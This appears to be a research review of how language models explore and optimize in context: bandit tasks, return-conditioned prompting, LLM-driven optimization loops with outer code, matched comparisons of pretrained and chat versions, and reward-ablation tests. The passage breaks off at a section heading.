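Poor play on a bandit task predicts poor results mainly in searches where the options' names and past experience give no guidance. It predicts much less when the model knows the subject, because the model can then start with a good option and never need to explore.

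As in bandits, researchers can test for this by using uninformative labels. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) used them in tasks where a model must work out the rules of an environment it can only partly observe, and performance fell across the environments. Karim and Keon cite a more drastic check by Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), who shuffled the results of gene experiments before showing them to a model. The model performed about as well as before, so it can't have been learning much from the results. Karim and Keon also cite Wainrib and colleagues (2026), who found that shuffling removed the gain in a different gene screen.

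## Can completion models raise a score by continuing a record of past attempts?

Completion models can raise a score on small tasks by continuing a record of past attempts, but in the early systems that did this, ordinary code outside the model did much of the optimizing. The code sorted the attempts, threw out the bad ones, set a target score or picked the best action. These systems date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are now far out of date. They are still relevant to goal-directed behaviour because they improved scores through text continuation, in some cases without any instruction to improve.

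### Asking for a higher score

Return conditioning means labelling past attempts with their scores, or "returns", and asking a sequence model to continue from a higher score. Suppose a robot starts at square 0 of a corridor and earns 10 points for each square it has advanced by the end. The code around the model writes each attempt as a score followed by nine positions, sorts the attempts, and adds a score that none of them reached:

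```
20: 0 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 2
40: 0 1 2 3 4 4 4 4 4
60: 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 6 6
80:
```

A model that is good at continuing patterns will write "0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8". The robot follows these positions and earns 80 points, more than in any earlier attempt. The code then labels the attempt with the score it actually earned, so even a wrong guess adds correct information to the record.

This prompt contains no goal and no statement that points are good. If the last line began with 10, the same model should be just as likely to write "0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1". The preference for high scores comes from the code that writes the target.

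Bayes' rule shows when this works. For a perfect predictor, the probability of writing attempt $\tau$ after the record $H$ and the target score $g$ is

$$p(\tau\mid g,H)=\frac{p(g\mid\tau,H)\,p(\tau\mid H)}{p(g\mid H)}$$

Here $p(\tau\mid H)$ is how plausible the attempt is as another line of the record, and $p(g\mid\tau,H)$ is how likely it is to earn the target score. In the corridor, it is obvious from the record which attempts earn 80. If the attempts are paths through a grid and the score depends on the distance to a hidden square, it is much harder to tell which attempts earn the target score. Then $p(g\mid\tau,H)$ is about the same for every attempt, and the model just imitates the record, including its mediocre attempts.

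Researchers first used this method with models trained for it, called Decision Transformers. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes how such a model takes the remaining reward as input before each state and action. Ideally, the model contains a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each target return. A prompted language model lacks this training, so it must infer the link between attempts and scores from the prompt.

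### A cup, a grid and a pole

In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) tried return conditioning on several control tasks. In the simplest, a robot arm must bring a marker to a cup, and the score rises toward 100 as the arm's final position gets closer. The researchers took a complete path worth 100 and made four worse versions by stopping it 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way. The prompt listed the four shortened paths, followed by "100:" and the starting position. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 could to some extent write a path that scored above 90, higher than any of the examples.

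The researchers tested 11 cup positions and varied the record by sorting or shuffling the paths and including or omitting the scores. These changes affected the average score, and the researchers conclude that a visible pattern across the attempts is crucial. But they already knew the solution, and the prompt contained four fifths of it. The model only had to extend a line, so this task involves no exploration.

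The second task has a hidden goal on a 9 × 9 grid. The player starts in the centre, makes 20 moves, and scores 100 minus 10 times its final distance from the goal. The record started with 20 random attempts that scored from 6 to 78. A single continuation did not produce a better attempt, so the researchers let the model play 50 episodes. Before each episode, their code sorted the best attempts and set a target by adding a random amount of up to 20 to the best score so far.

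The smaller and older models sometimes repeated mediocre behaviour from the record. The largest and newest, text-davinci-003, consistently found a solution within 50 episodes. The researchers ran five trials per model and measured the highest score reached, which can also rise by luck. A player moving at random would end at least one of 50 episodes exactly on the goal in roughly 45% of trials, but would do so in all five trials only about 2% of the time (own calculation). So text-davinci-003 probably got something useful from the record.

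In the third task, CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it and scores a point for each step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. After 100 random episodes, several models improved on average over the next 100, and text-davinci-003 began to push back and forth to keep the pole upright. When 0 was one of the action labels, models tended to fall back on writing 0, a habit from text that can look like a preference for an action. The researchers therefore used 1 and 2 as the labels.

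In both the grid and CartPole, the model and the code each did part of the optimization. The model had to continue the record in a way consistent with a higher score, while the code kept the best attempts, sorted them and raised the target.

The paper calls its models "pre-trained", but it lists the davinci models in the InstructGPT series, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The success of text-davinci-003 on the grid could therefore depend on instruction training, although the researchers used it only to continue text. Google's PaLM, which the paper lists outside that series, did about as well as text-davinci-003 at completing artificial sequence patterns (74% against 75%). That suggests instruction training isn't needed to continue a pattern, but the reported grid and CartPole results are for OpenAI's models.

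### Prediction with an explicit argmax

*Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022) uses the model only to predict what would happen after each available action. Code then picks the action with the best predicted outcome, a step called an argmax.

To evaluate an action, the code asks the model for a series of predictions:

1. Does the episode end after this action?
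2. What reward does the action bring?
3. What is the next state?
4. Which action would the player take there?

The code repeats these questions until the model predicts the end of the episode. For each prediction, it puts relevant examples from past play in the prompt, such as earlier steps with the same action. It then adds up the predicted rewards, giving less weight to later ones, and takes the action with the highest total:

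$$Q(o_t,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{u}\gamma^{k-1}r^{(k)},\qquad a_t=\arg\max_a Q(o_t,a)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current state, $r^{(k)}$ is the predicted reward at step $k$ of the imagined episode, and $u$ is its last step. Suppose the player stands on square 2 of a row and can earn a reward of 1 by choosing "try goal" on square 4. Trying at once earns nothing. With $\gamma=0.8$, an imagined episode that moves right twice and then tries earns the reward at the third step, where it counts for $0.8^2=0.64$. An episode that goes left first and then turns back earns it at the fifth step, where it counts for only 0.41, so the code moves right.

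The argmax makes play somewhat better than the past play that the model imitates. This better play enters the record, so the model simulates better play in the next round, and the argmax improves on that. When actions have equal totals, the code picks one at random, which provides some exploration before the player has found any reward.

The researchers tested this on six small tasks: a row of eight squares, the same row with a meaningless second number in the state, a 3 × 3 maze, catching a falling ball, shooting two descending aliens, and bringing a moving point to rest. They compared the full method with a version without the argmax, a version that looked up past events instead of prompting the model, and an ordinary learning algorithm. Only the full method learned a good policy on all six tasks.

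The version without the argmax acted at random until it had succeeded three times, then had the model imitate only successful episodes. In the alien game, it had succeeded only once or twice by the end of training, while the full method learned to shoot one alien and then both. The comparison suggests that the argmax matters a lot, but the two versions also differ in how they explore and which episodes the model reads. Each result comes from only four runs, and the prompts included hints, such as whether the current square was the goal.

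Only the largest of five models, a version of OpenAI's Codex, learned consistently. GPT-J, InCoder, OPT-30B and a smaller Codex learned nothing beyond the simple row of squares. The models also had different training data, so size alone may not explain the result. According to the paper, OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3 further on program code, which would mean it was trained only on prediction. It learned to play these games because code outside the model turned its predictions into choices.

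### Keeping the best solutions

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prompt a model with earlier solutions and their scores, sorted from worst to best, and an instruction to write a new solution that beats them. Their code usually requests eight solutions per step, scores them, and keeps the best 20 found so far for the next prompt.

In the first task, the model searches for the slope and intercept that minimize a line's error. It is given the error for each pair it has tried, but not the formula. GPT-4 needed an average of 17 different pairs when the answer was close to the starting points and 116 when it was far away. The error is a quadratic function, so a program designed to use this fact could find the answer after six well-chosen evaluations (own calculation).

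GPT-4 was often good at following a trend. If the error fell as the second number went from 7 to 6 to 5, GPT-4 was the most likely of the models to try 4 next, much like the model in the corridor. But trends could also mislead the models. On a function with a long curved valley, they jumped to (0, 0), where the value was much lower than at the starting points, and then often got stuck far from the minimum at (20, 400). The models also sometimes proposed a pair already in the list, even after writing that they would provide a new one.

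The second task was the travelling-salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The table shows how much longer the best route found was than the shortest possible one, averaged over five problems. Farthest insertion is a simple rule that builds a route by adding one city at a time.

| Cities | text-bison | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Farthest insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
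| 15 | 4.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 30.4% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 219.8% | 133.0% | 11.0% | 9.8% |

All the models in these two tasks had instruction or chat training. Only the third task used a pretrained model as the optimizer. The goal was to find a phrase that helps another model solve school maths problems when placed at the start of its answer. The pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2-L found "Break this down.", which led to 79.9% correct answers. The instruction-tuned version found a longer phrase that led to 80.2%, a difference of about four problems out of 1,319 (own calculation). The well-known phrase "Let's think step by step." led to 71.8%.

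The pretrained model's prompt looks like a record to be continued. It opens with a sentence about creating text that improves precision on maths problems, then lists phrases from worst to best, each preceded by its score. The model started from an empty phrase and "The answer is", which both gave about 33% accuracy on the training problems, and by step 13 it had produced "Let's do it:", which gave 75.1%. This is good evidence that a pretrained model can take part in this kind of search, but one similar result for the two versions doesn't replace the matched comparisons on bandits.

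The record helped the instruction-tuned version. When it was given only the starting phrase and its score and wrote 50 phrases at once, none beat the starting phrase, which gave 60.8% on the test problems. With the growing record, it found a phrase that gave 76.3% after about five steps of eight phrases each.

Listing the best phrases last also gave better results than listing them first or ordering the list randomly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the phrases nearest the end influence the output most. A model that only wrote variations on the last few lines would then tend to improve, because the code keeps the best variations and moves them to the end. The scores also helped, since hiding them while keeping the order made results worse. Altering the rewards tests their role more directly.

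### Pushing pucks and swinging ropes

*In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (Van der Merwe and Jha, 2025) tested return conditioning on harder robot tasks with GPT-4o, a chat model. A simulated robot strikes a puck to slide it to a goal, or swings a rope so that its tip passes through a target point. Each attempt consists of three numbers, such as the angle, length and duration of a push. One version of each task varies hidden physical properties such as friction, and the other moves the goal.

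The table shows the average distance from the goal for the best of 20 attempts, over 100 problems per task. Lower is better.

| Method | Puck, hidden physics | Puck, moving goal | Rope, hidden physics | Rope, moving goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Return conditioning | 0.030 | 0.107 | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| Task explained in words | 0.029 | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.022 |
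| Linear fit to 20 examples | 0.053 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o with the same kind of examples | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Return conditioning did worse than random changes on three of the four tasks. In one printed example, the prompt listed attempts with their distances from the goal, ending with one that missed by 0.044, and then asked for a distance of zero. GPT-4o gave almost exactly the same numbers as the first attempt, which had missed by 0.550.

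A distance alone doesn't show whether the puck went too far or stopped short, which may be part of the reason. But GPT-4o did about as badly when the prompt explained the task and gave the direction of each miss. In the example printed for that version, it repeated a push that had already left the puck 0.654 short.

Van der Merwe and Jha's own method, in the last row, uses about 300 attempts on similar problems, each paired with a correction that would have fixed it. The researchers calculated these corrections from solutions found by brute-force search in simulation. The prompt shows GPT-4o the 20 most similar examples, and the model writes a correction for the current attempt. On a real robot that rolls a ball, the method's best attempt missed by an average of 17 pixels, compared with 34 for a linear fit, though this was over only ten problems. The earlier search did the optimizing, and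 the model generalized from its results.

### How much does the code around the model contribute?

Most newer systems have a model propose solutions and a program score them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used this method to surpass the best known results on some open problems in mathematics. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, applied it to control tasks. In their setup, Google's Gemini 3 Pro is given the reward function as Python code, told to maximize the expected total reward, and writes programs that attempt the task. A separate program runs ten of these per round and puts the best one in the next prompt, along with the model's comments on it.

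This method matched or beat the best standard reinforcement learning algorithm in 15 of 19 environments, though it did worse on simulated robots that need fine control of their joints. In randomly generated grid worlds, the model wrote programs that plan a route by comparing the values of possible moves. In the 2022 system, people had to write that comparison into the outer code. The researchers still attribute the strong exploration to sampling and testing many programs each round, which the outer code does.

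| System | The model's part | Where the optimizing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | Predicts rewards, states and actions | An explicit argmax in the outer code |
| Mirchandani and colleagues | Continues from a higher score | Sorting and target-setting by code, extrapolation by the model |
| Yang and colleagues | Writes solutions meant to beat earlier ones | Selection and sorting by code, proposals by the model |
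| Van der Merwe and Jha | Adapts known corrections to a new attempt | Mostly an earlier search for solutions |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | Writes a program for the task | Selection by code, and planning inside some of the model's programs |

When code keeps the best controller found so far, a bad proposal wastes only one attempt. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a CartPole controller that scored 436 out of 500 on average. After reasoning that looked careful, a model made what it described as a small adjustment, and the score fell to 173.

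But past attempts don't always need to be selected by score before each new prompt. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate program-search system, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One samples programs from the model independently and keeps the best. The other shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, regardless of their scores. With the same $20 budget, the first method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and the second on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these results may be due to luck.

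*CodeEvolve* (2025) found a larger benefit from the outer code with a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. In packing 32 circles into a square, the full search beat the published result of Google's AlphaEvolve, but a simplified search and repeated prompting without earlier solutions did not. A stronger model may benefit less from the outer code, but the two studies differ in too many ways to establish this.

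The choice of model also matters. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 15 models into the same search loop on eight tasks. Models that did equally well without the loop often ended up with very different results. The best final results came from models that made frequent small improvements, while the novelty of a model's proposals didn't predict its success. The link between frequent improvements and final results is partly due to how the researchers define an improvement. They count one whenever the best score rises, and more rises tend to mean a higher final score. The finding about novelty doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that trying unusual solutions helps little unless the model can also build on the good ones.

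## How do pretrained models differ from their chat versions?

Chat training makes a model's choices more predictable in some games, but there is little evidence of how it changes exploration. Few studies have tested the same model on a bandit task before and after chat training. In the broadest of these, the two versions of Llama 2 earned similar scores but behaved quite differently. Most other before-and-after comparisons use tasks that only resemble bandits.

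### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same model before and after chat training, because two unrelated models also differ in size and training data. This usually requires an open model, since developers of closed models rarely offer the pretrained version.

A fair comparison also requires giving both versions the same prompt format. Chat models normally receive text inside a template that marks who is speaking, while pretrained models get plain text to continue. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models, testing each version in both formats to separate the effect of training from that of the template.

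Single answers hide a lot. At temperature 0, a model that gives "blue" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer "blue" every time. At temperature 1, the first tries something else in about half the rounds and the second in one round out of a hundred. Researchers therefore read the probabilities of the possible answers directly and rescale them to add up to 1:

$$\hat p(a)=\frac{p(a)}{\sum_b p(b)}$$

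Here $p(a)$ is the probability that the model's next word is the name of arm $a$, and the sum runs over all arms. Suppose a model gives "blue" 0.30, "green" 0.10 and words that name no button 0.60. The formula gives blue 75%, even though the model usually wouldn't name a button. Shapira and colleagues leave out a pair if either model puts less than 80% of its probability on valid answers. This check matters most for pretrained models, which put about 90% on valid answers when the prompt ended in a half-finished data record, but less than 10% with looser endings.

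Chat models sometimes refuse to choose. In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), 2.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers were refusals or unclear. The models tested gave such answers especially often in the first round with a new pair of slot machines, when a player has no results to guide the choice and can only explore.

Pretrained and chat models can also differ in how varied their answers are at the same temperature. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. The pretrained version spread its answers fairly evenly, while four versions with further training strongly favoured 7. At temperature 1, a chat model may therefore do less random exploration than its pretrained version, even if both rank the arms the same way.

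The label "base" can also cause confusion, because it doesn't always mean a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues call chat models "base models" when they answer without extended thinking, and the "Base" group in Guiomar and colleagues' button game consists mostly of chat models limited to one token.

### Two versions of Llama 2

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, gave 35 models seven experiments from psychology. The models ran at temperature 0 and normally answered with a single token. Five of the experiments involve exploration, learning from rewards or risk:

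| Task | What the player does | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Sees four results from two slot machines, then makes one or six choices | Directed and random exploration |
| Restless bandit | Chooses between machines that pay 60 and 40 on average and swap every 18 to 22 rounds | Whether reported confidence matches accuracy |
| Instrumental learning | Plays four two-armed bandits in mixed order, 24 rounds each | How fast the player learns, and whether it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones |
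| Two-step | Picks a planet, reaches it 70% of the time, then trades with an alien for treasure | Whether the player takes the chance of landing elsewhere into account |
| Balloon | Earns a point per pump but loses that balloon's points if it pops | Risk-taking |

LLaMA-2-70 is the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2-70-chat is the chat model made from it. They scored about equally well across the tasks but differed markedly in random exploration, risk-taking and patience. A questionnaire measured patience by offering a choice between money now and more money later. The pretrained version mostly chose the money now, while the chat version would wait for the larger amount.

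The difference in random exploration is hard to interpret. Coda-Forno and colleagues measure random exploration by how much less a player's first choice depends on the difference in rewards when six choices remain instead of one. By this measure, the chat version explored more than people, and the pretrained version explored little. But at temperature 0, a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the apparent randomness must come from differences between prompts, such as the exact dollar amounts or which letter names which machine. Such randomness wouldn't lead a model to return to a machine it had neglected.

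In the balloon task, the pretrained and chat versions behaved in opposite ways but got the same score. Most models either never inflated a balloon or never stopped, and both strategies earn nothing. Models also had to write 1 to stop and 0 to inflate, so a model that tended to write one of these digits would look extremely cautious or extremely reckless. In the CartPole experiments, models did tend to default to 0 when it was one of the action labels.

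The questionnaire has a similar weakness. In most of the published questions the earlier payment is option 1, so a model that tends to write "1" looks impatient. The prompts also contain the model's previous answers, which a pretrained model may simply repeat. Each model answered the questionnaire only once. The two versions clearly respond differently to these prompts, but I don't think the results show that they differ in their attitudes to risk or delay.

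### Beating people without exploring

Coda-Forno and colleagues describe seven well-known models in detail, including both versions of Llama 2. All but Google's text-bison earned more than people on the horizon task, but they generally explored little. The chat version of Llama 2 was the exception, though only in random exploration.

The four results at the start reveal enough for a greedy player to beat people without learning anything more, because people give up some reward to explore. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the standard version, in which the machines' average rewards differ by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30 points and each machine's rewards have a standard deviation of 8. After two results from each machine, a player who picks the one with the higher average is right about 89% of the time (own calculation). Most mistakes happen when the machines are nearly equal, so they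 lower the reward by only about 0.7 points per choice on average.

This strategy works poorly on the restless bandit because the better machine keeps changing. Most of the seven models did badly, even though they were told in the prompt that exploring both machines is necessary for the best result. GPT-4 and Claude 1 were the exceptions.

### What the regression across models can tell

Coda-Forno and colleagues also used regression to relate the models' features to their behaviour. One feature was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common part of chat training that rewards answers people prefer. The regression groups models with their fine-tuned versions, so part of the comparison is between closely related models.

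RLHF was associated with better "meta-cognition" in the restless bandit (coefficient 0.46, p < 0.001). Models with RLHF were also 11.7% closer to people on average in a separate comparison across all ten behavioural measures. Larger models performed better and planned more in the two-step task. None of the reported regressions has exploration as its outcome.

The score for meta-cognition is

$$1-(\text{accuracy}-\text{scaled confidence})^2$$

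If a model picks the right machine in 90% of rounds and nearly always reports full confidence, it will score about 0.9 when each choice is scored separately (own calculation), even if it can't tell its good choices from its bad ones. Some of the apparent benefit of RLHF could therefore come from better play or a habit of sounding confident.

Of the 35 models, 24 descend from Llama 2 (own count), so the sample is also less varied than 35 unrelated models would be. The group without RLHF includes several instruction-trained models, so it doesn't represent pretrained models.

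### A bias that can appear without chat training

The clearest result for a pretrained model on a bandit-like task concerns relative value. Suppose a player chooses in some rounds between machine A, which pays about $15, and machine B, which pays about $18, and in other rounds between C, which pays about $21, and D, which pays about $24. B has a high relative value because it usually pays more than A, while C has a low one because it usually pays less than D. If the player later has to choose between B and C, C is the better choice by about $3, but a player who has only learned which machine pays more in each pair will pick B.

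*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tested for this with eight machines, grouped into four fixed pairs, whose average payouts ranged from $15 to $36. The model first made 60 choices within these pairs. After each choice, the prompt showed what both machines had paid, so the model had no need to explore. It then chose once from each of the 28 possible pairs, without feedback. In 16 of these, one machine had been the better of its original pair and the other had been the worse. The machine that had been the better one pays more on average in ten of the 16, so an ideal player would pick it 62.5% of the time.

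The standard prompt lists what each machine paid. A second version also states how the two payments in each round compare. The researchers ran four chat models and gemma-7b, a pretrained model from Google. The table shows how often each picked the machine that had won its old pair:

| Player | Standard prompt | Prompt with comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-7b, pretrained | 61% | 91% |
| Average of four chat models | 72% | 93% |
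| Ideal player | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

The nearly ideal 61% doesn't show that gemma-7b judged the machines correctly. The model had learned little from the standard prompt, and weak learning mixed with random choices could give the same figure. With comparisons, it learned the original pairs much better but then misjudged the new ones. At a rate of 91%, it chose wrongly in at least three quarters of the cases where the other machine paid more (own calculation).

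Hayes and colleagues also looked for the two kinds of value inside gemma-7b. They recorded the 3,072 numbers in its final hidden layer just before each choice. They then fitted a separate regression to each number to test whether it varied with the difference in the machines' average payments (absolute value), the difference in relative value, or both.

With the standard prompt, 19% of these numbers were significantly related to absolute value and 3% to relative value. With comparisons, 2% were related to absolute value and 72% to relative value. So the wording changed both what the model represented and what it chose. The researchers did not alter these numbers to see whether the choices would change, so the link between the numbers and the choices could be only a correlation.

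The experiment shows that this bias can arise without chat training. Hayes and colleagues did not test a chat version of gemma-7b, so the experiment can't show whether chat training strengthens the bias. In their earlier study, the bias disappeared when they asked two chat models to estimate each machine's payout before choosing, but they did not try this with a pretrained model.

### Matched pairs on related tasks

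West and Potts compared the same versions of Llama 3.1 at rock-paper-scissors. The opponent could read the model's move probabilities and played the move that beats the model's most likely one. A perfectly random player would break even. Per 100 rounds, the pretrained model with 70 billion parameters lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's own chat version lost 50 more than it won.

The pretrained model usually gave its most likely move a probability of about 50%, while the chat version gave one move a probability close to 100% in some rounds. All the further-trained versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the pretrained models did not consistently show. In a bandit, a model with this pattern might commit to an arm too soon after a few rewards. But unpredictability is an advantage in itself only in rock-paper-scissors, so the pretrained model's better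 result there isn't evidence that it would explore well in a bandit.

Chat training can also change how much of the record a model uses. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models a series of coin flips and read the probability they gave to heads next. The coin's bias changed halfway through. They then fitted a rule that keeps running counts of heads, $\alpha$, and tails, $\beta$, and shrinks both before adding each new flip:

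$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+\mathbf{1}(\text{heads}),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+\mathbf{1}(\text{tails})$$

With $\gamma=1$ every flip counts equally, and lower values mean a shorter memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best fit fell from 0.88 in the pretrained version to 0.47 in the chat version. These values correspond roughly to averaging over the last eight flips and the last two (own calculation). A bandit player with a memory as short as the chat version's could not tell an arm that pays 60% of the time from one that pays 40%. The best fit also fell for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.49 to 0.31, but it rose for Mistral 7B, from 0.69 to 0.91, so these three pairs don't support a general rule.

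Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on the pretrained models, which kept favouring heads. It had somewhat more effect on the chat versions. A hint to explore may therefore also affect pretrained models less than chat versions, though Gupta and colleagues did not test such a hint.

In the largest matched comparison, Shapira and colleagues tested how well pretrained models and their chat versions predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The pretrained version predicted better in 213 comparisons and the chat version in 22. When both versions had the same prompt format, whether plain text or chat template, the pretrained version still did better about five times as often. The chat version more often did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, before there was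 any history. It also better predicted choices in one-shot games and lotteries.

This suggests that pretrained models are better at continuing a record of human play, but a model that predicts people's choices well may still play differently from them. Suppose a person switches arms once in 100 rounds. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a player who follows it never switches.

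*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta et al., 2025) found a similar gap in Centaur, a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices well in a two-armed bandit whose arms swapped reward probabilities after 50 rounds. When it played the bandit itself, it sometimes kept choosing the same arm after the swap. Llama 3.1 70B predicted choices less well but adapted better. The main text describes this Llama as a base model, but the supplement identifies it as the Instruct version, so this comparison doesn't include a pretrained model either.

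### Conclusions that rest on chat models

Comparisons of pretrained models with their own chat versions on bandit tasks remained rare in 2025 and 2026. Most of what researchers know about language models in bandits therefore comes from models with chat, instruction or reasoning training. These findings include GPT-4's tendency to settle too early, the apparent benefit of summarized histories and the influence of misleading names. Austin and colleagues' finding, in initial tests, that Llama 3.1 8B explored too little also came from the Instruct version. The score-raising systems of 2022 and 2023 don't supply the missing evidence, because code outside the model did much of the optimizing.

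*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3 70B often learned the best choices in a small two-step task from rewards in its prompt. The paper attributes this to training on next-token prediction, but it does not compare versions of the model with and without chat training. The model also didn't have to do the early exploration itself, because the researchers' code made random choices in the first seven of 30 episodes.

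A pretrained model could get stuck less or more often than its chat version. Its more varied answers should bring it back to neglected arms by chance, but pretrained models also tend to repeat what is in the prompt, which would keep them on the arm they have used most. The matched pair in SmartPlay doesn't show which effect is stronger, because its bandit was too easy to reveal either one. Testing both versions of Llama 3.1 on the hard five-button game, in both formats and with probabilities recorded in every round, would answer this for that model.

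## Does the reward in the prompt drive the improvement?

The reward in the prompt drives much of the improvement when a model has no other way to tell good attempts from bad ones. When the model already knows a lot about the task, as it often does with programming problems, the past attempts seem to matter more than their scores. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 reach nearly opposite conclusions, partly because they use different tasks and models and measure different things.

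### Changing only the reward

A rising score doesn't show that a model uses its rewards, because the prompt also contains the attempts. A model that reads ten attempts at a programming problem may pick up a useful idea from one of them without using the rewards. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the attempts fixed and changing only their rewards.

| Rewards in the record | If the model pursues the reward | If the model imitates the attempts |
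|---|---|---|
| True | It builds on the best attempts | It repeats good and bad attempts alike |
| Flipped, so that the worst attempt has the highest score | It builds on the worst attempts | No change |
| Random | It often builds on the wrong attempts | No change |
| Constant or absent | It can't tell from the scores what to build on | No change |

A model that ignores false rewards in this test may be trying to solve the task rather than just copying. If it recognizes that a program is correct, it may keep the program despite a recorded score of 0.

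The attempts have to be identical in every condition so that only the rewards differ. If a model plays a whole game with flipped rewards, it may write different attempts from the second round on.

Rewards can also improve play without the model reading them, if code outside the model uses them to remove failed attempts from the prompt.

### A loop with only attempts and scores

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can do reinforcement learning without changing their weights. Their code sends the model a task, scores the answer, and adds the answer and its score to the next prompt, with the word "Reward" before the number. It doesn't sort the attempts or remove the bad ones, unlike the code in return conditioning and most other early systems for raising scores.

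The prompt also includes an instruction. In one version, the code alternates between an instruction to explore, by giving an answer completely different from all earlier ones, and an instruction to exploit, by using the earlier attempts to find an answer with a higher reward. In the other, the model chooses each time whether to explore or exploit.

One of the tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 plays the game and also scores each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certainly still possible). In a printed example with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt starts with 10 − 4 = 6, which gets 3 points, and continues with 13 − 6 = 7, which gets 0. Keeping the first step and changing the second can lead to the solution, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24. The scores therefore help to locate the mistake, although they come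 from the same model and add no outside information.

Another task is ScienceWorld, a text game in which the player does school science experiments, such as boiling water, and earns points for completing parts of them. The researchers also used problems from AIME and HMMT, two difficult American math competitions for school students.

They compared the loop with three other methods. In Self-Refine, the model comments on its own answers and revises them. In Reflexion, it writes a reflection on each attempt and its score. The third method takes the best of many independent attempts.

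| Task and model | Song and colleagues' loop | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Best independent attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 44% | 49% |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4.1 mini (points out of 100) | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B | 47% | 43% | 33% | – |
| HMMT, Qwen3-32B | 33% | 17% | 23% | – |
| AIME, Qwen3-32B with thinking | 80% | 83% | 70% | – |
| HMMT, Qwen3-32B with thinking | 60% | 57% | 60% | – |

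In the fourth task, creative writing, the model had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence, and GPT-4.1 scored the coherence. A separate automated judge preferred the loop's text to Reflexion's in 59% of comparisons and to the best independent attempt in 94%.

The advantage was largest in the Game of 24 and small or absent in mathematics when the model reasoned at length. The scores for the Game of 24 and ScienceWorld count the best attempt so far, so both variety and learning can raise them. A model that follows an instruction to try something completely different will solve more problems at least once, even if it ignores its rewards.

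Song and colleagues tested whether the reward drives the improvement by changing parts of the loop. Results got worse when they set every reward to 0 or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt. A version that showed no rewards and always asked for a different answer did much worse than the full loop. Always asking for a higher reward worked about as well as the full loop, so the model didn't need an explicit instruction to explore.

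These checks suggest that the rewards help, but they don't fully isolate the effect. The version without rewards also lacked the instruction to exploit. In the Game of 24, a constant reward of 0 marks good steps as hopeless, so the model may have done worse because false scores misled it. That would show that the model uses the scores, but not that true scores are better than none.

In one test, GPT-4.1 mini wrote abstracts for 30 papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have already known the abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. After 200 rounds, the loop reached 0.59, compared with 0.46 for Reflexion, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts.

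The model must have gotten useful information from its record here, since it couldn't have memorized these abstracts. But this kind of score doesn't penalize length, so a model can raise it by writing longer abstracts with more of the likely technical terms. Running the same loop with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the actual rewards.

### Flipped and random rewards on programming problems

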